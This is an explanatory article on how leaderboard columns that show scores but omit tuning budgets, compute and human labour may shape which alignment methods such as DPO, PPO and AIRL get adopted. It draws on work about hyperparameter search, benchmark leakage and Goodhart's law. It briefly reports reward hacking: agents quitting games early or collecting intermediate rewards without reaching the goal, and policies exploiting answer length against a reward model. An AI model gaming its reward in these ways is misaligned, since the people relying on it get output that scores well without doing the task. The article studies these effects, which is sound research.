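# How Leaderboard Columns Influence the Choice of Alignment Methods

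## Leaderboards and the alignment methods they rank

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or methods for training them, by their results on a shared test. Each row is an entry, and each column shows one quantity, such as accuracy or an average over several tasks. Engineers use leaderboards to choose a model for a product, and researchers use them to find out which existing method a new one has to beat.

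Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, also has leaderboards. Many of the methods on them belong to reward learning, which means inferring what people want from demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback instead of using a hand-written reward function. A typical row lists a method's name, a few scores and perhaps their average. Often no column records the computing and human work needed to produce the scores. If readers choose methods by what the columns display, those omissions could affect which methods other people study, use as a baseline for judging new ones, or build into the systems they train.

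### Who fills in the table

Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, collected 1,045 leaderboards for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They read the documentation and wrote to the people in charge where it was unclear. The leaderboards all follow much the same basic routine, in which a contributor makes a submission, someone evaluates it, and the operator adds the resulting record to the ranking table.

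What the contributor hands over varies a good deal. On 62% of the leaderboards it is a finished score, which may come from a research article or from the contributor's own test. On 41%, the operator or an independent judge receives the model itself and runs the test. On 9%, contributors run the test questions through their own models and send in the answers for grading. Fewer than 3% rely on judges who compare the outputs of two models side by side, and a handful have people rate models directly. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some leaderboards accept several kinds of submission.)

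The first figure comes almost entirely from one website. Papers With Code, which let any registered user add or edit results, hosted 566 of the 1,045 tables, and 564 of those accepted finished scores. Of the other 479 tables, about one in six accepted finished scores, and on roughly nine in ten the operator or a judge ran the models. Coursera reports that Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, so more than half of the tables in the survey are now gone.

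Replacements for Papers With Code have appeared. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, launched a feature that lets a benchmark dataset have its own leaderboard and automatically gather scores from the pages of individual models, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Badges show whether a result is verified or came from the community, as Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* explains. Niels, of the company's open-source team, has also been reviving Papers With Code. He uses AI agents to read papers and generate the tables, and he checks the results.

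These arrangements limit what an operator can verify. An operator who receives only a score has to trust it. Some operators ask for more. MathVista, a leaderboard for mathematical reasoning with images, also requires the model's output files so that its operators can recompute the score. But even a complete set of outputs doesn't show the training runs that the contributor tried and discarded.

Leaderboards sometimes leave out data that their pages already contain. Zhao and colleagues found that the source code of the page for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, contained entries called "Hardware Burden" and "Operations per network pass", but the displayed ranking showed neither. Nearly a fifth of the leaderboards they examined had no link to a publication, codebase or website for the models listed. A fixed layout also restricts how readers can sort the entries. *MetaLead* (2026)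 presents a hand-compiled dataset of leaderboards and labels each result as a baseline, a proposed method or a variation on one. Those labels might help a practitioner notice a baseline that ranks just below the top and is cheaper to run.

### How reward learning works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to collect more of it. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In practice, the policy is the model researchers are training: a controller for a simulated robot, or a language model whose actions are the words it produces. Somebody has to write the reward function, which is hard to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, or that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal.

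One way round the problem is to learn from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. A variant called DAgger collects more examples from the demonstrator while the policy is learning. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also uses a discriminator, but designs it so that researchers can extract a reward function from it.

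Learning from demonstrations is limited because several different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Comparisons are easier for people to provide, since they only have to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour and do not have to perform the task.

To turn such choices into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests:

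P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, and r(x, y) is a score for response y. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that the judge picks y₁. P depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when y₁ scores 1 higher, and about 88% when y₁ scores 2 higher. For a simulated robot, y₁ and y₂ are stretches of movement instead of responses.

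People train a reward model to supply r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, then adjust the whole model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. The resulting model is an estimate of the reward people have in mind, which stays unknown.

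The next step is to train a policy against the estimate, often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts too far from a frozen copy of the original language model. A fourth network estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text, and PPO raises the probability of words that turn out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turn out worse. PPO also clips the update, which removes any benefit from changing a word's probability beyond a set ratio in one round. Training therefore requires running four large models and updating two of them, the policy and the network that predicts reward.

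Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective just described, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and uses the fact that the best possible policy for that objective has a known mathematical form. Solving that form for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref is the same for the frozen reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a normalising term that would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a quantity that a program can calculate directly from the preference pairs and the two models' probabilities. The policy itself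 then acts as the reward model.

Lambert reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use it widely because it is simple. PPO and DPO both depend on hyperparameters, settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) and β.

### Three kinds of table

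Tables of training methods rank procedures such as PPO, DPO and behavioural cloning by how well the resulting policies perform. Each score therefore reflects both the procedure and how well someone carried it out.

Leaderboards such as RewardBench rank reward models, typically by how often they score the response that people preferred above the one that people rejected. This test takes little compute because nobody needs to train a policy, but it also doesn't measure how well a policy trained with the reward model would perform. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers fit a reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

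Tables of finished models rank systems that people can use, regardless of how they were made. On the website Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The text table of Arena (2026) listed 427 models on November 22, 2026, based on 9.2 million votes. Its columns give each model's rank, score, price and median cost per task. The price and cost columns cover using the model, and no column gives the cost of training it. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the coding scores as the output of a Bradley–Terry model, which here compares whole AI models instead of single responses.

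A finding about one kind of table may not hold for the others. If a model trained with DPO reaches the top of Arena, it may have started from a better base model or learned from better data, and Lambert judges that both matter far more than the choice among DPO's many variants. The model's rank would then be weak evidence about DPO as a method. Likewise, if extra tuning reverses the order of two training methods in a robot simulation, that does not show that Arena's ranking is equally fragile.

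However, selection can enter all three. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allow a company to test several unreleased variants of a model anonymously and see the results in private. After release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Those votes should correct for a variant that was merely lucky in the first round, but they don't show how many variants the company tried.

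### From a training run to a row

To add a training method to a leaderboard, a researcher usually chooses the data and some candidate hyperparameter settings, then trains a policy with each setting, repeating runs with different random seeds because chance affects the outcome. The researcher then compares the runs on some measure, keeps the best setting, and publishes its score on the test.

*GRAIL* (2026), a paper on inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, shows the tuning stage of this process unusually clearly, because its appendix lists the chosen settings alongside the alternatives. For behavioural cloning, the batch size (the number of examples per update) was 8, chosen from 8, 16 and 32, and the learning rate was 0.001, chosen from 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005. For GAIL, the appendix lists three values each for batch size, learning rate and the discount on future rewards. Trying every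 combination would mean nine configurations for behavioural cloning and 27 for GAIL. According to the appendix, the selected values gave the best and most consistent performance. A leaderboard would normally include only the result from the selected values.

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, published a table of the more common sort. Their paper introduces a software library of reward-learning and imitation methods, and they tested four of the methods on simulated robots that have to run, hop or swim. This is the row for AIRL, with the two reference rows needed to read it:

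| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 ± 22 | −272 ± 36 | −60 ± 59 | 1 ± 7 | −22 ± 63 |
| Expert | 2408 ± 110 | 3465 ± 162 | 2631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2673 ± 112 |
| AIRL | −110 ± 37 | 3444 ± 189 | 2675 ± 24 | 276 ± 6 | 722 ± 81 |

Each number is the average total reward over five training runs with different seeds, and the ± gives a 95% confidence interval. This is careful reporting by the field's standards. The runs were meant to check that the code worked, and nobody declared a winner.

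Averaging the results across tasks would hide how much each method's performance varies. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert, AIRL averages 0.66 over the five tasks, although it matches the expert on two of them and barely beats random on Ant. GAIL has the highest average of the four methods, 0.95, but the lowest score on Half Cheetah. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) documents the same problem in software that traces the causes of failures in computer systems. There, a lead in the overall score held on every subsystem when it was larger than the lead's spread across subsystems. Most smaller leads reversed on at least one subsystem.

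The table gives separate task scores but omits other information, such as the number of hyperparameter settings tried. AIRL reaches little more than a quarter of expert level on Walker. Gleave and colleagues note that AIRL's inventors never tested it on that task, so the method may be bad at it. Alternatively, a longer search might have found settings that work. The library's code repository contains the hyperparameters they used, but the paper does not report how many others they tried first, so a reader cannot weigh the two explanations.

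The paper also doesn't report compute. Behavioural cloning is plain prediction from examples, while GAIL and AIRL run a reinforcement learning algorithm inside their training loop, so the methods almost certainly need different amounts of compute. The amount of human labour is just as hard to determine, because the credits list Taufeeque as the person who benchmarked the algorithms but don't give any hours. Labour matters more when people have to judge the results themselves, as in BASALT, a competition built on tasks in Minecraft.

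Finally, the paper does not state which measure was used to tune AIRL, an omission specific to reward learning. Each simulated task has its own scoring function, the true reward, which the method is not supposed to see. The researcher can see it, because it produces the numbers in the table. If the researcher picks the learning rate that earns the most true reward, that choice gives the method some information about the reward. Someone who wants to use AIRL on a task with no scoring function would need to know which measure was used, since they could not tune it using the true reward.

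## The argument that columns influence adoption

The gaps in a table like the one for AIRL matter most if they affect what people do next. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaderboards show few quantities, usually scores, and leave out the tuning, compute and human work behind them.
2. The omitted quantities are large enough to change the order of the methods.
3. Researchers, reviewers or users act on the displayed order.
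4. Different columns would therefore lead people to adopt different methods.

A survey that found tuning budgets and labour on most leaderboards would refute the claim that tables show few quantities. Arena already displays price and cost per task, so the claim is weaker for finished models than for training methods. The claim about order would fail if the ranking stayed the same when every method had the same tuning budget, compute and human help. The claim that people act on the order would fail if a study controlled for other influences, such as ease of use and available code, and found no link between a method's rank and its adoption.

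The conclusion needs its own evidence, because people might follow the displayed order and still ignore a new column. The most direct test would be to add a cost column to some tables but not others, then compare which methods people adopted. If the column made no difference, the conclusion would be false even if all three premises were true.

### The leaderboard as a consumer

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes the argument in economic terms. It is an opinion paper about natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language, and it relies on reasoning and examples rather than an experiment.

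In economics, the utility of a good is the benefit a consumer gets from it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat utility as a number, so a consumer might assign 10 units to two apples and 8 to an orange. Here the goods are models, and the consumers are the practitioners who use them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also treat the leaderboard as a consumer, which they acknowledge is odd for something inanimate, so that they can compare its utility function with that of practitioners. If a ranking matched practitioners' priorities perfectly, the two functions would be identical.

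They assume only that every model on a leaderboard faces the same held-out test data. They give the utility functions in words, which amount to this:

U_leaderboard(m) = f(rank of m)

U_practitioner(m) = g(accuracy, compactness, speed, fairness, …)

Here m is a model, f never falls as the rank improves, and g never falls when one property improves and the others stay the same. The exact shapes of f and g are unknown, and g differs between practitioners.

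Suppose, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do, that three models score 78%, 81% and 92% on some task. A new model with 85% accuracy would take second place. Raising its accuracy to 91% would make it noticeably better for a practitioner, but it would still be second, so the leaderboard's utility would not change. That utility is a step function of accuracy, rising only when a model overtakes another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that leaderboards give people no incentive to build a lightweight model with about 85% accuracy. This doesn't quite follow from their definition of utility, since second place can still be worth something. It also requires assuming that contributors gain little from any place below the top.

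A model's cost affects its utility to a practitioner but not to a leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define cost as any sacrifice needed to use a model, chiefly its size, energy use, training time and response time. Their example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which achieved the best results on several tasks but was too large for researchers to reproduce fully. Such a model can have high utility for a leaderboard and none for a practitioner. Practitioners also benefit from robustness, such as when a model handles unfamiliar data or works equally well for all demographic groups, but a typical ranking doesn't account for either.

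Their list of sacrifices does not include tuning trials or hours of labelling. Whether it should depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who downloads a finished model does not have to repeat the search that produced it, but someone who wants to train a new robot with AIRL may have to search for settings again and collect new demonstrations. For that reader, both are sacrifices needed to use the method.

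Since practitioners want different things, no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose that leaderboards require contributors to report statistics such as training time, model size, delay and energy efficiency. They doubt that contributors would do so voluntarily, and point out that models often reach a leaderboard before a conference could require the figures. Readers could then filter out models that are too large, or weight each statistic and re-rank the table. A leaderboard's operator could also estimate a shared utility function for a group of users by asking, for example, what they would pay to cut a model's delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

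### A worked example

In a hypothetical comparison of two methods, a reader values each tuning trial at 0.005 points of score and each hour of labelling at 0.05 points.

| | Score | Trials | Labelling hours | Score minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 85.0 | 200 | 40 | 82.0 |
| Method B | 84.5 | 5 | 2 | 84.4 |

Method A loses 1.0 point for its trials and 2.0 for its labelling. Method B loses only about 0.1 in total, so it moves ahead of Method A.

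The result depends on the prices. A leads by 0.5 points but used 195 more trials and 38 more hours, so B comes out ahead whenever

195 × (price per trial) + 38 × (price per hour) > 0.5

If we deduct 0.001 points per trial and 0.005 per hour of labelling, A stays ahead, with 84.6 against roughly 84.5 for B. With no penalty for labelling, B wins only when the penalty per trial exceeds about 0.0026 points. With no penalty for trials, B wins when the penalty per hour of labelling exceeds about 0.013 points.

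A large laboratory with spare computers could therefore sensibly choose a different method from a small team that pays its annotators, even if both read the same table. If the developers of A publish labels and settings that also work on the reader's task, the reader pays for neither. A fixed price per hour is also a simplification, since a team that can afford only ten hours of labelling cannot use A at any exchange rate.

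The calculation also takes both scores as given. With 200 trials, B might have scored more than A, but checking this requires an estimate of the best score to expect from a given number of trials, which cannot be derived from a price. Arena's private tests hide the number of attempts for finished models too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena was offering these tests to a small group of preferred companies under an undisclosed policy.

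### Exchange rates on real leaderboards

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, made a similar calculation for four AI systems on tau2-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Utility was the success rate minus λ times the cost in dollars. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first until λ reached 0.0514, when o4-mini overtook it. That value of λ corresponds to giving up about five percentage points of success to save a dollar per attempt.

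On *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a test of building 3D games, the top choice changes at a much lower value per dollar. Grok 4.5, running in a coding tool called Grok Build, scored 71.19, 1.30 points below the best entry, but cost $7.99 per task instead of $24.88. It becomes the better choice if saving a dollar per task is worth more than about 0.08 points. Both cases concern the cost of running a finished system, so they don't show that counting tuning or labour would change the ranking of training methods.

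The way people set up a system can also affect its score. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing an agent's orchestration, meaning how it plans and checks its steps, raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. Neighbouring leaderboard entries often differ by much less. When Huang compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, 39 of the 45 pairs were too close to call under his rule, which required a clear difference of at least two points. When gaps are this small, an omitted quantity can easily reverse the order of two entries, but that order was often not well established.

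Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard that puts the utility idea into practice. It measures speed, memory, fairness and robustness alongside performance, then converts everything into units of performance. To find the exchange rate for memory, the program sorts the models by performance, divides the difference in memory between each pair of neighbours by their difference in performance, and averages the results. If the average is 0.5 gigabytes per point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The final score is

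Dynascore(x) = Σ w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M, perf)

where M(x) is model x's value on metric M, w_M is the weight on that metric, and AMRS, the average marginal rate of substitution, is the exchange rate. Performance gets half the total weight by default, and readers can change the weights.

With the default weights, the ranking stayed close to that of SuperGLUE, an established language benchmark, and the model DeBERTa came first on all four tasks. The largest change was a drop for T5, a slow model that uses a lot of memory. For the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, Ma and colleagues then moved some of the weight to speed and memory. FastText, a small older model with a performance score of 53, rose from last place to third and overtook T5, which had scored 73. So the extra measurements changed the ranking most when a reader cared a lot about them. The default exchange rates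 are also weak because they come from the models that developers happened to submit, and nobody asked users which trade-offs they would accept.

### From a column to a choice

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, worked out how a laboratory would respond if it wanted a high benchmark score. A designer publishes a weight for each test item, and the laboratory then divides its effort among activities such as collecting data and running more training. Its best choice is

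a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

where a* is the effort put into each activity, v is the list of published weights, A describes how much each activity improves each item, and C describes what the effort costs. If the weights change, so does the effort, and an item with zero weight improves only as a side effect of other work. This supports the step from acting on a table to changing behaviour. But the model assumes that the laboratory cares about the score, so it can't show that real laboratories do.

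Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, combined a similar model with data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved more in categories where they were behind their competitors, which would be expected if they respond to rankings, but also if weak skills are easier to improve than strong ones. They kept their particular strengths, however, and usage spread across more developers, so a shared table did not push them all towards the same kind of model.

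One of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's own examples counts against the idea that reporting is enough. The leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, displayed each model's size but ranked by accuracy, and most submitted models were still large. There might have been even fewer small models without the column, but displaying size clearly did not produce many. In their talk slides, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that cost-sensitive rankings would encourage low-cost models. That is a bigger change than adding a column, because it alters which model comes first.

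People also build cheap models without any reward from a leaderboard. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT, the language model it imitates, and keeps 97% of BERT's language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky attribute such models to the practical benefits of lower costs, which would exist whatever the leaderboard displayed. Lower costs matter to researchers too. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study, recommends showing prices because the cost per query often limits what academics can do.

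### Leaked tests, invalid tests and Goodhart's law

The argument about columns applies even if every displayed score is accurate. It differs from the complaint that test data has leaked into training, because a leak makes the score itself misleading. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models before developers adapt them to follow instructions, by letting them continue writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same tests with their answers, including 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered its average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first place to last. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. A column for compute or labour would not have revealed the leak.

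A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or quality the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. It also notes that alignment benchmarks often target qualities with disputed definitions, such as harmlessness. A table could still rank models on a poor test of harmlessness even if it reported every trial and every hour of labelling.

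Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a good measure once people try to increase it. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about monetary policy. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts, central banks chose targets that had tracked inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen:

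- **Regressional:** the measure is only partly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches unusual cases in which the earlier correlation no longer exists.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising the measure directly does nothing for the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone, or some system, deliberately manipulates the measure.

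Reward learning can run into Goodhart's law during training, before any leaderboard is involved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of the law's causal form. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favour length, and a policy trained against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Its experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

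Aouad and colleagues add that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is how far the policy may move. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. More labelling therefore helps, but each further improvement requires many more comparisons than the last.

On leaderboards, the process is slower. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a score may be valid for the systems researchers first checked it on, then lose validity as people develop new systems mainly to raise it. A ranking that omits the resources a method requires can be misleading on the day it appears, without any such process. But Goodhart's law does apply to the proposed remedy. If a leaderboard began to rank methods partly by their number of tuning trials, a contributor could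 run 195 trials on a similar task, carry the best settings over, and report only the last five trials.

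## Hyperparameter search

A method's tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter settings that researchers tried, or the compute they used to try them, before choosing the run to report. Published scores are usually the best of several attempts, and the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts. A method can therefore rank higher simply because its inventors searched for longer.

Papers seldom report how long the hyperparameter search was. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on natural language processing. They found that 74% of the papers gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Dodge and colleagues point out that leaderboards don't show the search budget either.

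### Equal settings and equal tuning

Researchers who want a fair comparison can run every method with the same settings, such as a learning rate of 0.000001 and a β of 0.1. They can also give every method the same tuning budget and use the best settings found for each.

Using the same hyperparameter value for different methods causes trouble when the symbol means something different in each. In DPO, β scales how far the policy has moved from the reference model. SimPO, a later variant, has no reference model, and its β scales the average log-probability of the words in a response. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the best β for each method on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The best values found were 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO, so any shared value would have been far from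 the best for at least one of them.

Equal budgets avoid that problem, but they are not always fair either. Some methods have more hyperparameters than others. Five values for each of two hyperparameters make 25 combinations, while five for each of six make 15,625, so 20 trials cover much less of the larger space. Dodge and colleagues add that people already know which ranges work for a popular method, and nobody can measure how much that experience helps. Trials also take different amounts of time. In one of their experiments, a neural network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. At those speeds, 25 trials of logistic regression take as long as one trial of the network.

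### The expected best score

Dodge and colleagues proposed that instead of a single best score, researchers publish a curve showing the best score to expect after one trial, two trials and so on. Researchers can calculate the curve from the trials they have already run, assuming they picked each setting at random, independently of the others.

Let V be the score of one randomly chosen setting, measured on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between settings. After n trials, the best score V*ₙ is at most v only if all n scores are at most v. Because the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

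P(V*ₙ ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The chance that the best score is exactly v equals the chance that it is at most v, minus the chance that it is below v. To get the expected best score, multiply each possible score by its chance and add up the results:

E[V*ₙ] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Nobody knows P(V ≤ v) exactly, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it as the share of completed trials that scored v or less. Suppose four trials scored 46, 47, 49 and 52. For n = 2, the formula gives those scores weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best of two trials is 49.75. The curve has to stop at the number of trials the researchers ran.

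Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average, because the formula treats trials as if the same one could be drawn twice. Their alternative averages the best score over every possible group of n different trials. For the four scores above, the average over all six pairs is 50.17. In simulations built from real tuning results, with 25 trials per method, the original formula wrongly ranked a simple network above a better one at the upper end of the curve. However, an unbiased estimate can also be noisier. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

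When scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score from n trials is μ + cₙσ, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. cₙ is 0 for one trial, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.87 for twenty. Suppose method A averages 50 across its settings with a standard deviation of 1, while method B averages 48 with a standard deviation of 3.

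| Trials | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| 50 | 52.2 | 54.7 |

A leads with up to three trials and B leads with four or more, because B overtakes A when cₙ passes 1. A is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only a few trials, and B for someone who can run many. Suppose A's inventors run 20 trials of their own method and only three of B, which they treat as a baseline. They would expect to publish 51.9 for A and 50.5 for B. A would lead by more than a point, although B leads by 1.7 when both methods get 20 trials.

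A reader who knows both methods' search budgets can sometimes draw a conclusion even when the budgets differ. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it further would not overturn the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, its lead could come from the extra budget, the method itself or both.

The same crossing happens with real data. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on the task of sorting film reviews into five grades from negative to positive. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the network did from then on. The best accuracies were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, so a table of best scores would have shown only that the network was more accurate.

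Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate search budgets that earlier papers had not reported. For BiDAF, a reading comprehension model, the expected best score reached the published one only after 55 trials, which took 18 days on a GPU. In a paper that introduced a test of logical inference, the simplest baseline's published score matched the expected best after about two trials, and the proposed model's after about 20. With larger budgets, every method on that test scored substantially higher than published, and the top method varied with the budget. These estimates depend on the search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, since the original papers did not report theirs.

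A curve of this kind would help explain AIRL's poor result on the Walker robot. If the expected best score was still rising at the last trial, the search was probably too short, whereas an early plateau would suggest that the method itself was the cause.

### Two older cases

The best-known demonstration comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones, an arrangement that GAIL borrows for imitation. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of the many GAN variants published by then on four image datasets, using the same network architecture for all. They chose settings by random search and examined how the results changed with the number of settings tried. Reproducing the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor.

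With enough tuning and random restarts, most of the GAN variants reached similar scores. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any of them consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN, a version from the original 2014 paper. They concluded that improvements might come from computing budgets and tuning more than from changes to the algorithm. Their procedure favours methods with few hyperparameters, which they accepted because people who apply the methods face the same search.

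In one language modelling study, tuning changed the ranking of the models. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time, had fallen behind two newer designs, recurrent highway networks (RHN) and a network found by automated search (NAS). Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three with the same automatic tool, which needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

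| | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The models in each column are similar in size, with 24 to 28 million parameters. The LSTM went from last to first. It led NAS by 1.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 statistically robust on this data. The LSTM also won on a second dataset and roughly tied with the RHN on a third.

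Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Inventors test a new method every day while building it, and usually run the old one only as a baseline.

They also retrained the best settings with new random seeds to check whether the tuning tool had just found lucky runs. The selected runs were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun on validation data. Luck therefore accounted for a few tenths of a point of perplexity, far less than the improvement from tuning.

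### Alignment methods tuned separately

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for alignment, comparing DPO with seven related methods that also learn directly from preference pairs. Each policy started from a language model already trained to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For most methods, they tried at least six values of β with each of four learning rates. The work took about 651 GPU-days.

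The eight methods fall into two groups according to their loss, the quantity that training reduces. Write r_w for the score that the policy implicitly gives the preferred response and r_l for the score of the rejected one. The two kinds of loss are then

pairwise: φ(r_w − r_l)

pointwise: ψ₊(r_w) + ψ₋(r_l)

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 13 and 11. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, so adding 10 to both scores changes the loss.

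The table gives each method's best result in four tests. The summaries column is the percentage of 500 comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare answers to general instructions, and corrects for their length. The maths column is the average percentage of correct answers over six tests. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B). The last column is the number of settings that the published search lists imply for AlpacaEval 2 at 8B.

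| Method | Loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Maths, 14B | Settings tried, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 32.8 | 18 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 32.3 | 18 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 31.5 | 7 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 32.8 | 24 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 30.8 | 28 |
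| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 30.8 | 36 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 31.0 | 24 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 30.8 | 24 |

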